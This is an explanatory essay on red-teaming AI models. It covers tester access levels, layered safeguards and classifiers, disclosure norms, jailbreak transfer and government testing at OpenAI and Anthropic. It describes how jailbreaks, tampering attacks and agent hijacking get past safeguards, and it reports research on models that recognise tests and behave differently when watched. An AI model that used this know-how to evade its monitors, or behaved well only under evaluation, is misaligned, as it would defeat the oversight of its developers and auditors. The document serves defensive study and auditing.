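# Tester access to AI systems and the usefulness of red-team findings

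## What red-teamers can see and what they report

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system on behalf of its defenders to find its weaknesses. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy, and people used it in computer security long before they applied it to artificial intelligence. In AI, a red-teamer is a person or team that tries to get a model to give help it should withhold, such as advice on growing a pathogen or code for breaking into a bank. The developer, the company that builds and provides the model, can then fix the weakness, ideally before a criminal or a hostile state finds it. Red-teamers may be the developer's own staff or outsiders, including contracted firms, government institutes, academics and hobbyists.

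Red-teamers mostly look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests without being redesigned for each one.

### One request and the barriers in its way

A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, meant to stop the model from giving harmful help. Large developers use several at once. Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks one of OpenAI's recent models to find an unknown flaw in a popular browser and write code that exploits it.

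The first obstacle is the model's own training, because developers train models to decline such requests, and this works most of the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before GPT-6 Astra's release, reports refusal rates on the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the model starts to answer anyway, safety classifiers can still block the answer. These are separate models that check requests or answers for harmful content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, describes how they work. In higher-risk uses, "activation classifiers" monitor the numerical patterns inside the model as it writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the text on its way to the user while another check decides whether the content is harmful. In every conversation, a fast classifier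 also flags anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes it to a slower "safety reasoner", a model that classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks high-risk answers. The combined monitor still misses some cases. On a deliberately difficult test set, it caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

OpenAI also acts against accounts. A user who keeps trying will cross a risk threshold, and OpenAI may respond with an automated review, sometimes a human one, and then with stricter blocking, loss of the sensitive capabilities, suspension or a ban. With Astra, the company also made the model itself refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

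Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar stack, in which classifiers block a request to the Claude Fable 5 model, notify the user and pass the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic sets these classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" is meant to make a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary land among harmless requests, where it gains the attacker little. The margin also inconveniences legitimate users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate biologists.

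A red-teamer testing from outside may not be able to tell what caused a refusal. The model may have produced it, a classifier may have blocked the request, or the account may have switched to a stricter setting earlier. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) includes this among the limits of outside testing, where the tester cannot study a filter separately from the system it protects.

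### What a tester can see

Security researchers classify testers by how much of the system they can see, and Casper and colleagues applied the same terms to AI. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which anyone with a paid subscription can also do.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as classifier scores or token probabilities (the odds the model gives to each possible next piece of text). When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards, OpenAI let it see the classifiers' labels in real time and the safety reasoner's written reasoning, neither of which customers see.

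A tester with white-box access can inspect and use the model's weights, activations and gradients. Weights are the numbers set by training, activations are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients show how a small change somewhere in the system would change the result. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it, but not to any classifiers a company runs around its own hosted copy. White-box access makes a large practical difference because a program can follow gradients towards an input that gets the result the tester wants, whereas a black-box tester has to guess, look at the answer and guess again.

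Outside-the-box information consists of documents, training details, policies and internal test results that describe the system. For example, the UK institute also received the exact wording of the policy that OpenAI's safeguards enforce. For full audits, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, would also include governance records and interviews with staff.

Researchers draw the lines between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning, which is further training on data the tester chooses, as a white-box technique. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access and reserve the white-box label for testers who can also rewrite the training objective. They class access to a helpful-only model, a version without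 the training or filters that make a model refuse, as black-box because the tester still only sends prompts and reads answers. "Black-box" can therefore describe both an ordinary subscriber and a contractor testing with the classifiers switched off, so readers learn little from the label without a list of what the testers actually had. Casper and colleagues separately argue that serious audits need more than black-box access.

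### Permission, skill and time

"Access" can also mean permission to test. A tester who understands a safeguard thoroughly may still be banned within hours, because a red-teamer's traffic looks exactly like an attacker's. To keep working, that tester needs an exemption from bans and from rate limits, the caps on how many requests one user may send. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits alone can keep evaluators from running enough trials for a statistically meaningful result. Cost can also limit testing. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model has written anything, in biology for example, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and an honest tester without an arrangement would pay the same charges. Legal permission takes the form of a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith and follow stated rules.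 Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to adopt targeted safe harbors.

Skill is a separate factor. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic distinguishes expertise in hacking from expertise in handling language models, and an attacker may have plenty of one and little of the other. The scale also rates how much work remains for someone who already has the "recipe" for a jailbreak, and separately scores how hard the recipe is to get. Skill also builds with experience. OpenAI prefers to rehire firms that have tested several of its earlier models because they already know its policies and classifiers.

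The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Four private firms worked on the safeguards of GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026. Computing power can replace some of the time testers need, and OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

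A red-team result means little unless the reader knows what access the testers had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's internal red-teamers could read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, which made jailbreaks easier to find than they would have been from the model's public responses. An outsider would probably need longer than such a team to break the same safeguard, though it is hard to say how much longer. Failure to find a jailbreak is stronger evidence that safeguards work when the testers had more access. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards with grey-box access and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. Although OpenAI wrote those criteria, this is better evidence that the safeguards are strong than the same result from four subscribers would be.

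### How much a report gives away

A tester who finds something can report it at any of four levels of detail.

1. It states that a weakness exists, perhaps with a word on how serious it is. The developer learns that it should look, and so does everyone else who reads it.
2. It names the class of attack, for instance attacks that split a forbidden task into pieces which look harmless one by one. This tells a developer where to look without supplying anything that works.
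3. It gives worked examples, a handful of prompts with the answers they drew. The developer can reproduce the failure and train a classifier on it.
4. It gives the full method with working prompts, so that a reader can repeat the attack and make new variants.

The same finding usually appears in several versions with different levels of detail. OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce them. It publishes a summary in the system card but keeps a longer safeguards report internal because parts of it could help attackers.

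Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak technique the top score for discoverability if anyone can look it up, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publishing the method can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity rating even though the model has not changed, which is a reason to publish less. There is also a reason to give defenders more detail. Defenders of ordinary software can often confirm a flaw without exploiting it, but defenders of machine-learning systems often cannot, so the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wants disclosures to include working demonstrations more often.

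### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key has to remain secret, and a key is short and easy to change. Engineers have since applied this principle well beyond cryptography, and many of them consider a system weak if its security depends on hiding its design.

Some of this carries over to AI. Anthropic publishes a long list of the cybersecurity tasks that its classifiers should and should not block, and the standing instructions that it gives its models. Its security does not depend on keeping either one secret.

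A cipher has a key that is separate from its design and can be changed quickly, but a learned safeguard has no such key. A classifier's secret is the boundary between what it blocks and what it allows, which training has spread across many weights. Anyone who can see the classifier's scores can learn where that boundary is, and the developer has to retrain the classifier to change it.

An attacker can learn something even from a notice that a safeguard has been triggered. At launch, Fable 5 limited its help on certain requests about building advanced language models without telling the user. After what the software developer Simon Willison described as a "huge outcry", Anthropic agreed to show users when its safeguards limited a response. In a statement reproduced in Hacker News' *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company conceded that visible safeguards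 are "easier to work around" and warned that it would have to block more harmless requests for a while to compensate.

Secrecy is still not a good foundation for a safeguard, because attackers learn by querying, documents leak, and employees change jobs. Kerckhoffs's principle remains useful as advice to test whether a safeguard holds against an opponent who knows the design. OpenAI does roughly that when it lets its own red-teamers read its policies, while keeping those details from the public.

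### Coordinated disclosure in software

People in software security have argued for decades about what to publish and when. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the early internet. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and the public later, on an agreed or announced schedule. CERT/CC's *CVD Guide* defines the process broadly to include gathering reports from finders, passing them among the parties concerned, and disclosing both flaws and remedies. The embargo is the period when a finding stays private so that someone can fix the flaw.

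The arrangement grew out of a disagreement over when to publish flaws. Some people wanted them kept secret until a fix existed, but critics said this gave companies little reason to hurry. Supporters of "full disclosure" wanted everything published immediately so that users could protect themselves and companies would be under pressure to act, but this also helped attackers. In October 2000 CERT/CC chose a compromise. Route Fifty (2000) reported that CERT/CC would publish every reported flaw after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, though the limit was "not hard and fast". Addressing whether this meant a move to full disclosure, CERT/CC (2000) said it would not distribute exploits.

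Allan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training body, told Government Technology that the waiting period before disclosure suited criminals, who "don't need 45 days". Deadlines still spread, and the 90-day limit that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted in 2014 has since become a common default.

This kind of deadline assumes that the threat of publication makes the company work faster, and that a patch is normally available by the time the details come out, so publication harms only those who have not installed it.

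### Where a jailbreak differs from a bug

The second assumption fits jailbreaks especially poorly. A jailbreak has a success rate, whereas a software flaw is either in the code or not, even if exploiting it takes several tries. Using the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated searches, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises, while the safeguards were running. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0%, compared with 83.6% for the model without any jailbreak. The jailbreak had therefore barely reduced the model's ability, and the safeguards were stopping most of the attack. Further repairs brought the rate down to 0%, which is a good result for this attack, but a zero on a fixed set of tasks cannot show that a variant would also fail.

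*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the known weaknesses of AI systems are mostly independent of any particular model, so a jailbreak that works on one company's product may well work on another's. Telling only the first company leaves the others exposed, but telling them all increases the number of people who could leak the jailbreak. Software has the same problem when many products share a faulty component, but there the finder can usually check which products contain it.

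Often there is no exact patch for a flaw in a model, because nobody can point to the faulty line and correct it, as programmers frequently can with software. Anthropic concedes in a footnote that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix. The developer of a model can retrain it, retrain a classifier or block a wider range of requests. Any of these may stop the reported example but not similar attacks, and the developer would like a fix that stops the whole class. CSET warned that patches for machine-learning flaws tend to be partial and either expensive or considerably harmful to performance, and advised people to expect slow and imperfect repairs.

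An embargo that lasts until a flaw is fixed has no clear end if the flaw is never fully fixed. Bieringer and colleagues call the right form of disclosure for AI an open question. They suggest that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give developers time to adapt and would spread the work of preparing the data. However, a developer that hosts its own model can put a new classifier in front of every user the same day, whereas a software patch only takes effect once people install it. CSET expected responsibility to shift from vendors to users, which seems right for models that people download and run themselves but wrong for a hosted chatbot, where users can change nothing.

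Between 2024 and 2026, developers, governments and outside testers tried several arrangements for red-teaming AI systems, and their experience bears on three questions. How much must an attacker know about a system to break it? How much of an attack must a developer see to fix the underlying weakness, rather than just the reported example? Through what channels can testers report a finding to the developer, the government and the public without helping other attackers?

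## The argument that audits need more than black-box access

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models had worked with black-box access and at most a little documentation. Casper and colleagues thought this was bad practice and feared that regulators would make it the standard. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google had already told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

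Their paper is about audits, which are structured evaluations of a system's risks, and red-teaming is one part of an audit. They argue that black-box tests miss important failures, that auditors with deeper access find more of them, and that developers can grant this access without losing control of their models. They conclude that rigorous audits should include it.

### What each kind of access allows

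An auditor with black-box access can run a fixed set of test questions, write attacks by hand, run automated searches that use only the model's answers, and try attacks that worked on other models. But there are far more strings of 20 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) than particles in the known universe, so the auditor has to guess which inputs matter. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the flaw. When a black-box test does find a failure, the auditor learns little about the cause, and the usual remedy is to train the model on the failed examples.

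Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slow versions of white-box ones, because they use many queries to estimate gradients that a white-box auditor can compute directly. White-box access also allows attacks that no customer could carry out, such as latent-space attacks, in which the auditor alters the model's activations instead of looking for a prompt that would alter them. If the model still behaves well, it will probably also withstand prompts nobody has thought of yet, although the evidence for this came mostly from image-recognition models. Fine-tuning can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it.

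Auditors with white-box access can also study the model's internal workings. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. If they don't, the model can hardly be adapting its answers to them. They admit that these methods are still imperfect.

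Outside-the-box information mostly helps auditors decide where to look. The developer's code and settings can save them weeks of work, and internal test results show what the developer has already tested. Auditors can also find problems in the training data that no query would reveal. Researchers who examined widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed.

Casper and colleagues also concede that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people were among the most effective. They therefore base part of their case on the variety of attacks that white-box access allows. Gradient searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a person would be very unlikely to try.

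The paper surveys existing research and reports no new experiments. Its evidence is now dated, because it came from image classifiers, small open models, and commercial systems of 2023 such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, and developers have since added the layers of classifiers described earlier.

### Granting access without losing the model

When developers refuse deeper access, they usually cite the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could build their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. Some outputs that seem harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure in which developers can object to particular requests and someone settles the dispute.

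Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, into nuclear facilities. The legal terms could follow those of financial auditing, which include confidentiality clauses, written terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think an auditor under such rules would be about as likely to leak as an employee, or perhaps less likely, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

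That comparison works better for trade secrets than for safeguards. An auditor who has spent weeks with a safety classifier knows how to get past it and could write the method down in a notebook. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that leaked records of fine-tuning and classifier tests could help attackers, and that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. They propose temporary accounts, logs of everything the evaluator does, and access limited to what each person needs.

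### What later experiments found

Che, Casper and colleagues tested part of the 2024 argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which are forms of training meant to remove specific knowledge, to hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They then attacked the resulting models with five methods that only change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

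The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The unlearning method that scored best overall reduced this to 26%, about what guessing would achieve. The best prompt-based attack raised it only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Just sixteen steps of fine-tuning undid leading unlearning methods. One method limited the best tampering attack to 36%, but the resulting model often had difficulty writing fluently.

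Customers cannot tamper with the weights of a hosted model, so for closed models it matters more whether tampering predicts how well new prompts will work. Che and colleagues used the five prompt-based attacks to represent unforeseen attacks. Models that were more vulnerable to fine-tuning also tended to be more vulnerable to prompts, and fine-tuning generally drew out more than the best prompt did. An auditor could therefore use fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. The tampering attacks also needed less computation.

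This is good evidence for the 2024 claim, but it comes from variants of one small model with no classifiers around it. If a company hosts an easily corrupted model inside a system that is hard to break, results from tampering with the model alone would overstate what a customer could get out of it.

### Access levels and assurance levels

By 2026, researchers were trying to turn the general argument into terms usable in contracts or by regulators. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

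Access Level 1 gives testers basic information about the model and black-box access like the contractor's, including a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and the ability to switch off the classifiers. Charnock and colleagues consider it suitable for minor updates. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning, token probabilities, the classifiers' responses and a detailed account of the company's own tests, and is meant for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that Level 2 was "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already given parts of it to British and American government testers. Access Level 3 adds gradients, activations, direct study of the classifiers, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box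 access to a closed model.

They treat access, information and time as separate because more of one does not always make up for less of another. An evaluator with one week cannot use a thousand pages of documents. A backdoor, hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, is very hard to find from outside, however much the evaluator has read.

Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence an outsider can place in an audit's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as its models. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

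| Level | Access to the models | Duration | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, with classifiers on or off | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, with all safeguards removable | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
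| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Inspection of weights, training data and computing hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet imagined |

Auditors at AAL-1 largely trust what the company tells them, while those at AAL-4 would assume that it might be cheating, as arms-control inspectors do. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet, but guessed that each might become so during 2027 with heavy investment.

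White-box access appears only at AAL-3, so this scheme involves less access in the short term than readers of the 2024 paper might expect. The two schemes also differ in how they classify the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which Brundage and colleagues include in their black-box level and Charnock and colleagues count as grey-box. Stephen Casper is a co-author of both proposals and of the tampering study, so the agreement among these papers is less independent than it looks.

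### The "real attackers" objection

Spending heavily to test a model against gradient attacks looks wasteful if criminals only type prompts. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, a mix of academics and security practitioners, made this objection in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), before the main debate about language models began. They complained that researchers kept publishing powerful attacks on machine-learning models while actual attackers used simple tactics.

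Apruzzese and colleagues drew their evidence from industry. Facebook's spam detector had four layers, and the upper ones, which did not necessarily use machine learning, could stop most attacks. Phishing pages that a commercial detector recognised poorly relied on simple tricks known for decades, such as altering a company's logo, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had used gradients. In a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last of the top four to submit, so the query count alone doesn't show how long the attack took. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to estimate the resources an attack requires, including human effort, because real attackers won't bother with one that requires too much.

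Microsoft's AI red team reached a similar view from its own work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. In one test, a model that usually refused typed requests was much easier to jailbreak through its image input. In another, the team used handwritten prompts to combine several weaknesses in a product and extract private user data. A gradient attack on the model alone could have missed the product's other components and how they interacted. The paper also reports that handmade jailbreaks spread much more widely on internet forums than strings produced by gradient searches.

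Researchers still make this objection. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that detect intruders on computer networks, where an outsider has neither the detector's gradients nor a convenient way to query it. The point about queries does not apply to chatbots, which anyone can query for the price of a subscription.

The objection is convincing as advice about priorities. A red team with one week and a finished product should try simple prompts first and attack the whole system. Attackers also choose the easiest target. In 2026, the research group FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). It expects attackers who are refused by one model to try several others, which giving auditors white-box access to the best-defended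 model would not prevent.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is less convincing as a reason to do without white-box tests. Spammers and phishers attack in bulk for money, so Apruzzese and colleagues could learn a lot from what most of them do. A developer worried about biological weapons has to consider a rare attacker who may need to succeed only once. Gradient attacks may also leave no recognisable trace, and Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers might be using them: "we cannot prove it (yet)".

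Auditors don't need to imitate the typical attacker. Che and colleagues compare their tests to building standards, under which engineers design structures to bear several times the expected load. An outside red team may have only a few weeks, while attackers have as long as the model is available and can use methods that appear after its release. White-box access helps the red team partly make up for this.

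A model's weights may also leave the company's control. In *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, notes that a developer can update, restrict or withdraw a closed model and see how people use it, whereas anyone can download and alter an open-weight model. According to *TamperBench* (2026), the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only several months, and cheap tampering methods can strip out their safeguards. A company that plans to release its weights, or fears that someone will steal them, can expect attackers to have white-box access. Yet Che and colleagues found no report that Meta had tried tampering attacks before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3.

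### Weaknesses that carry over between models

An attacker who cannot see inside a closed model can use gradients from an open model to craft a prompt, then try that prompt on the closed one, which researchers call transfer. Casper and colleagues cite 2023 research in which attacks developed on open models also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, and they count these among the most effective attacks known at the time. Transfer weakens the "real attackers" objection, which assumes that attackers lack white-box access, because they need that access only to a sufficiently similar model.

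In September 2026, Matt Fredrikson, who runs the red-teaming company Gray Swan and teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, discussed such attacks on a podcast. The summary in CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson co-wrote the 2023 research, so this may partly be the same finding.

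Controlled studies suggest that jailbreaks transfer between models, but unevenly. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 380 pairings of 20 open-weight models. The more similarly two models represented text internally, the more often the same jailbreaks worked on both, and no highly similar pair showed low transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses. Another version of the same study, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity* (2025), describes transfer as inconsistent and especially hard against heavily safety-trained models.

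The results in *JailBound* (2026) fit this description. Attacks built on an open model from Alibaba's Qwen family transferred best to several other open models, less well to Google's Gemini models, and least to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The experiments could not separate the effect of the models' training from the effect of the safeguards around them. Transfer is therefore probably a weaker threat to the best-defended systems than it was in 2023, but it remains a threat.

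Defenders may also be able to use the fact that a jailbreak can transfer between models. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a jailbreak aimed at a model with 70 billion parameters also worked on one with 125 million. The researchers ask whether a developer could first run incoming prompts through a small, cheap model and look for signs of a jailbreak there.

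Because attacks can transfer between models, it is also harder to decide what to publish. A red-teamer who releases a working attack on an open model may give people a starting point for attacking closed ones.

### What 300 failed attempts show

Red teams often report that they tried many times and found nothing. If a team makes 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model, each with the same chance of success, *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is about 5% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher. If all 300 attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is therefore about 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound.

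Even a success rate below 1% can let a persistent attacker through. If the true rate were 0.3%, the red team would see 300 straight failures about 41% of the time. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have only a 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of failing every time, and so about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

To keep that attacker's chance of success to 5%, each attempt could have only about a 0.005% chance of working. Showing this with the same confidence would take roughly 58,000 failed attempts in a row. Few teams could make that many attempts by hand, which is a good reason to give them access that makes each attempt more informative.

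Measured rates for current models are often higher than those in the example. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For help with chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both added in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public red-teaming contests, so a beginner would probably do worse.

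Real attackers' attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each refusal, drop what fails and develop what nearly worked. Their chance of success can therefore rise as they go. They can practise on an open model, where nobody counts their attempts. They may also use a method that the red team never tried, in which case the red team's 300 failures are very weak evidence about their chance of success. One attack published since 2024 needed almost no information about its target. An attacker who succeeds once with a universal jailbreak can reuse it, and the next attempt may be close to certain to work. The 1% bound therefore applies only to attackers who behave like the red team and do not learn from their attempts.

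Account bans make persistent attacks harder, because an attacker who loses an account after 20 suspicious requests needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 tries. They don't stop an attacker who can get that many accounts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute says that safeguards have improved considerably, mainly because companies have put effort and money into them, but that the team has still jailbroken every model it has tested.

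### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic also depends on a model behaving the same way under test as it does with ordinary users. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites experiments in which language models distinguished evaluations from ordinary use more often than chance, even after researchers had removed the obvious clues. A model that can do this might follow its rules only during testing.

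More black-box testing cannot distinguish a model that always refuses dangerous requests from one that refuses them only when it detects a test, because both produce the same record however many prompts the auditor sends. A jailbreak that works during a test still proves that the weakness exists, but a refusal is weaker evidence that the model would refuse elsewhere, since it may have detected the test.

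Santos-Grueiro shows mathematically that there is a limit to how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and use. The limit depends on how much information about being tested is available in the parts of the model that shape its decisions. An auditor with white-box access can look for this information by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations.

Santos-Grueiro also trained open-weight models to rely less on such cues. The training reduced bad behaviour in several artificial cases, including models built to write insecure code when a particular cue appeared. In some of those models the insecure code stopped, but a probe could still detect the cue in the activations, which a black-box auditor could not have examined.

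## Government red-teamers with inside access at OpenAI and Anthropic

Testers at two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had parts of Access Level 2 before it had that name. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both bodies had "safety" in their names until 2025, as CyberScoop noted in *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

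OpenAI and Anthropic work voluntarily with government red-teamers. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI published *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic published *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Both accounts list what the testers could see, what they found and what the companies fixed.

### What the companies handed over

OpenAI gave its deepest access to AISI, which began testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Anthropic let both institutes test successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it uses to safeguard models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Bug bounty participants separately attacked the same classifiers.

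| | OpenAI to AISI | Anthropic to AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards before release | Non-public prototypes | Early versions of the classifiers, then each improved version |
| Models with less protection | Helpful-only versions | A range from completely unprotected to fully guarded |
| Policy | Internal guidance on biological misuse | Detailed content rules, including specific prohibited requests and grading criteria |
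| Signals from the safeguards | The safety monitor's chain of thought | Classifier scores in real time |
| Design and known flaws | Details of the safeguards' design | Architecture, documented weaknesses and internal safeguards reports |
| Protections switched off | Selected safeguards, and account bans | Different safeguards in different versions |

Red-teamers who test prototypes can find flaws before attackers have the product, while the developer can still easily change the design. If they also see the company's documentation of known weaknesses, they don't waste time rediscovering them.

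Testers can compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of its unguarded, helpful-only version. A jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question badly, and without this comparison testers can't tell whether the jailbreak made the answer worse or the model lacked the knowledge to begin with. Anthropic's testers could also develop an attack on an unprotected model first, then refine it against increasingly strong defences.

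Testers who can read the policy text know which answers count as failures, so they waste less time on permitted ones. In a separate campaign on ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates software for its user, 16 experts with biosafety-related doctorates sent OpenAI 179 submissions. Sixteen of these exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content.

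Classifier scores and the monitor's reasoning give testers a number or an explanation instead of a bare refusal. Testers who see only refusals cannot tell whether an attempt almost worked or had no chance of working.

Switching off protections one at a time makes weaknesses much easier to find. Suppose a system has three layers, and each independently misses one attack in ten. Only one attack in a thousand gets past all three, so a tester facing the whole system fails almost every time. Against a single layer, the same tester succeeds once in ten tries and soon has enough examples to study. Real layers are not independent, and an attack on one layer still has to be combined with attacks on the others before it threatens the product. In 40 hours of testing ChatGPT Agent, FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all.

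The ban exemption kept AISI from losing its accounts. As a test, OpenAI once sent two days of red-team traffic through its normal enforcement process. The system flagged every active red-teamer for human review, and staff banned them all.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

CAISI's team received early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, learned how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. An agent that can act on websites where its user is logged in is a tempting target because whoever controls the agent can act as the user.

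The team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, they would have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other security measures. (This is OpenAI's account; CyberScoop attributed the mistake to OpenAI's engineers.) The team then combined the two flaws with agent hijacking, which plants instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

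OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. The fix was probably this fast because part of the chain consisted of conventional software flaws. Repairing any one link also stops a chain, so the fix's speed is not evidence that agents became harder to hijack in general.

The case also supports CSET's argument for including demonstrations in disclosures. If CAISI had reported the two flaws when they still looked harmless, OpenAI could reasonably have given them low priority, but the working demonstration made them urgent.

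### Test, repair and retest

AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds. AISI attacked a prototype and reported what it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week from May until GPT-5's release in August, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's results. Anthropic stayed in daily contact with its government testers during critical phases.

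The first rounds used an older model, o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. By July, after four rounds, AISI had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI had patched all seven. By September AISI had sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

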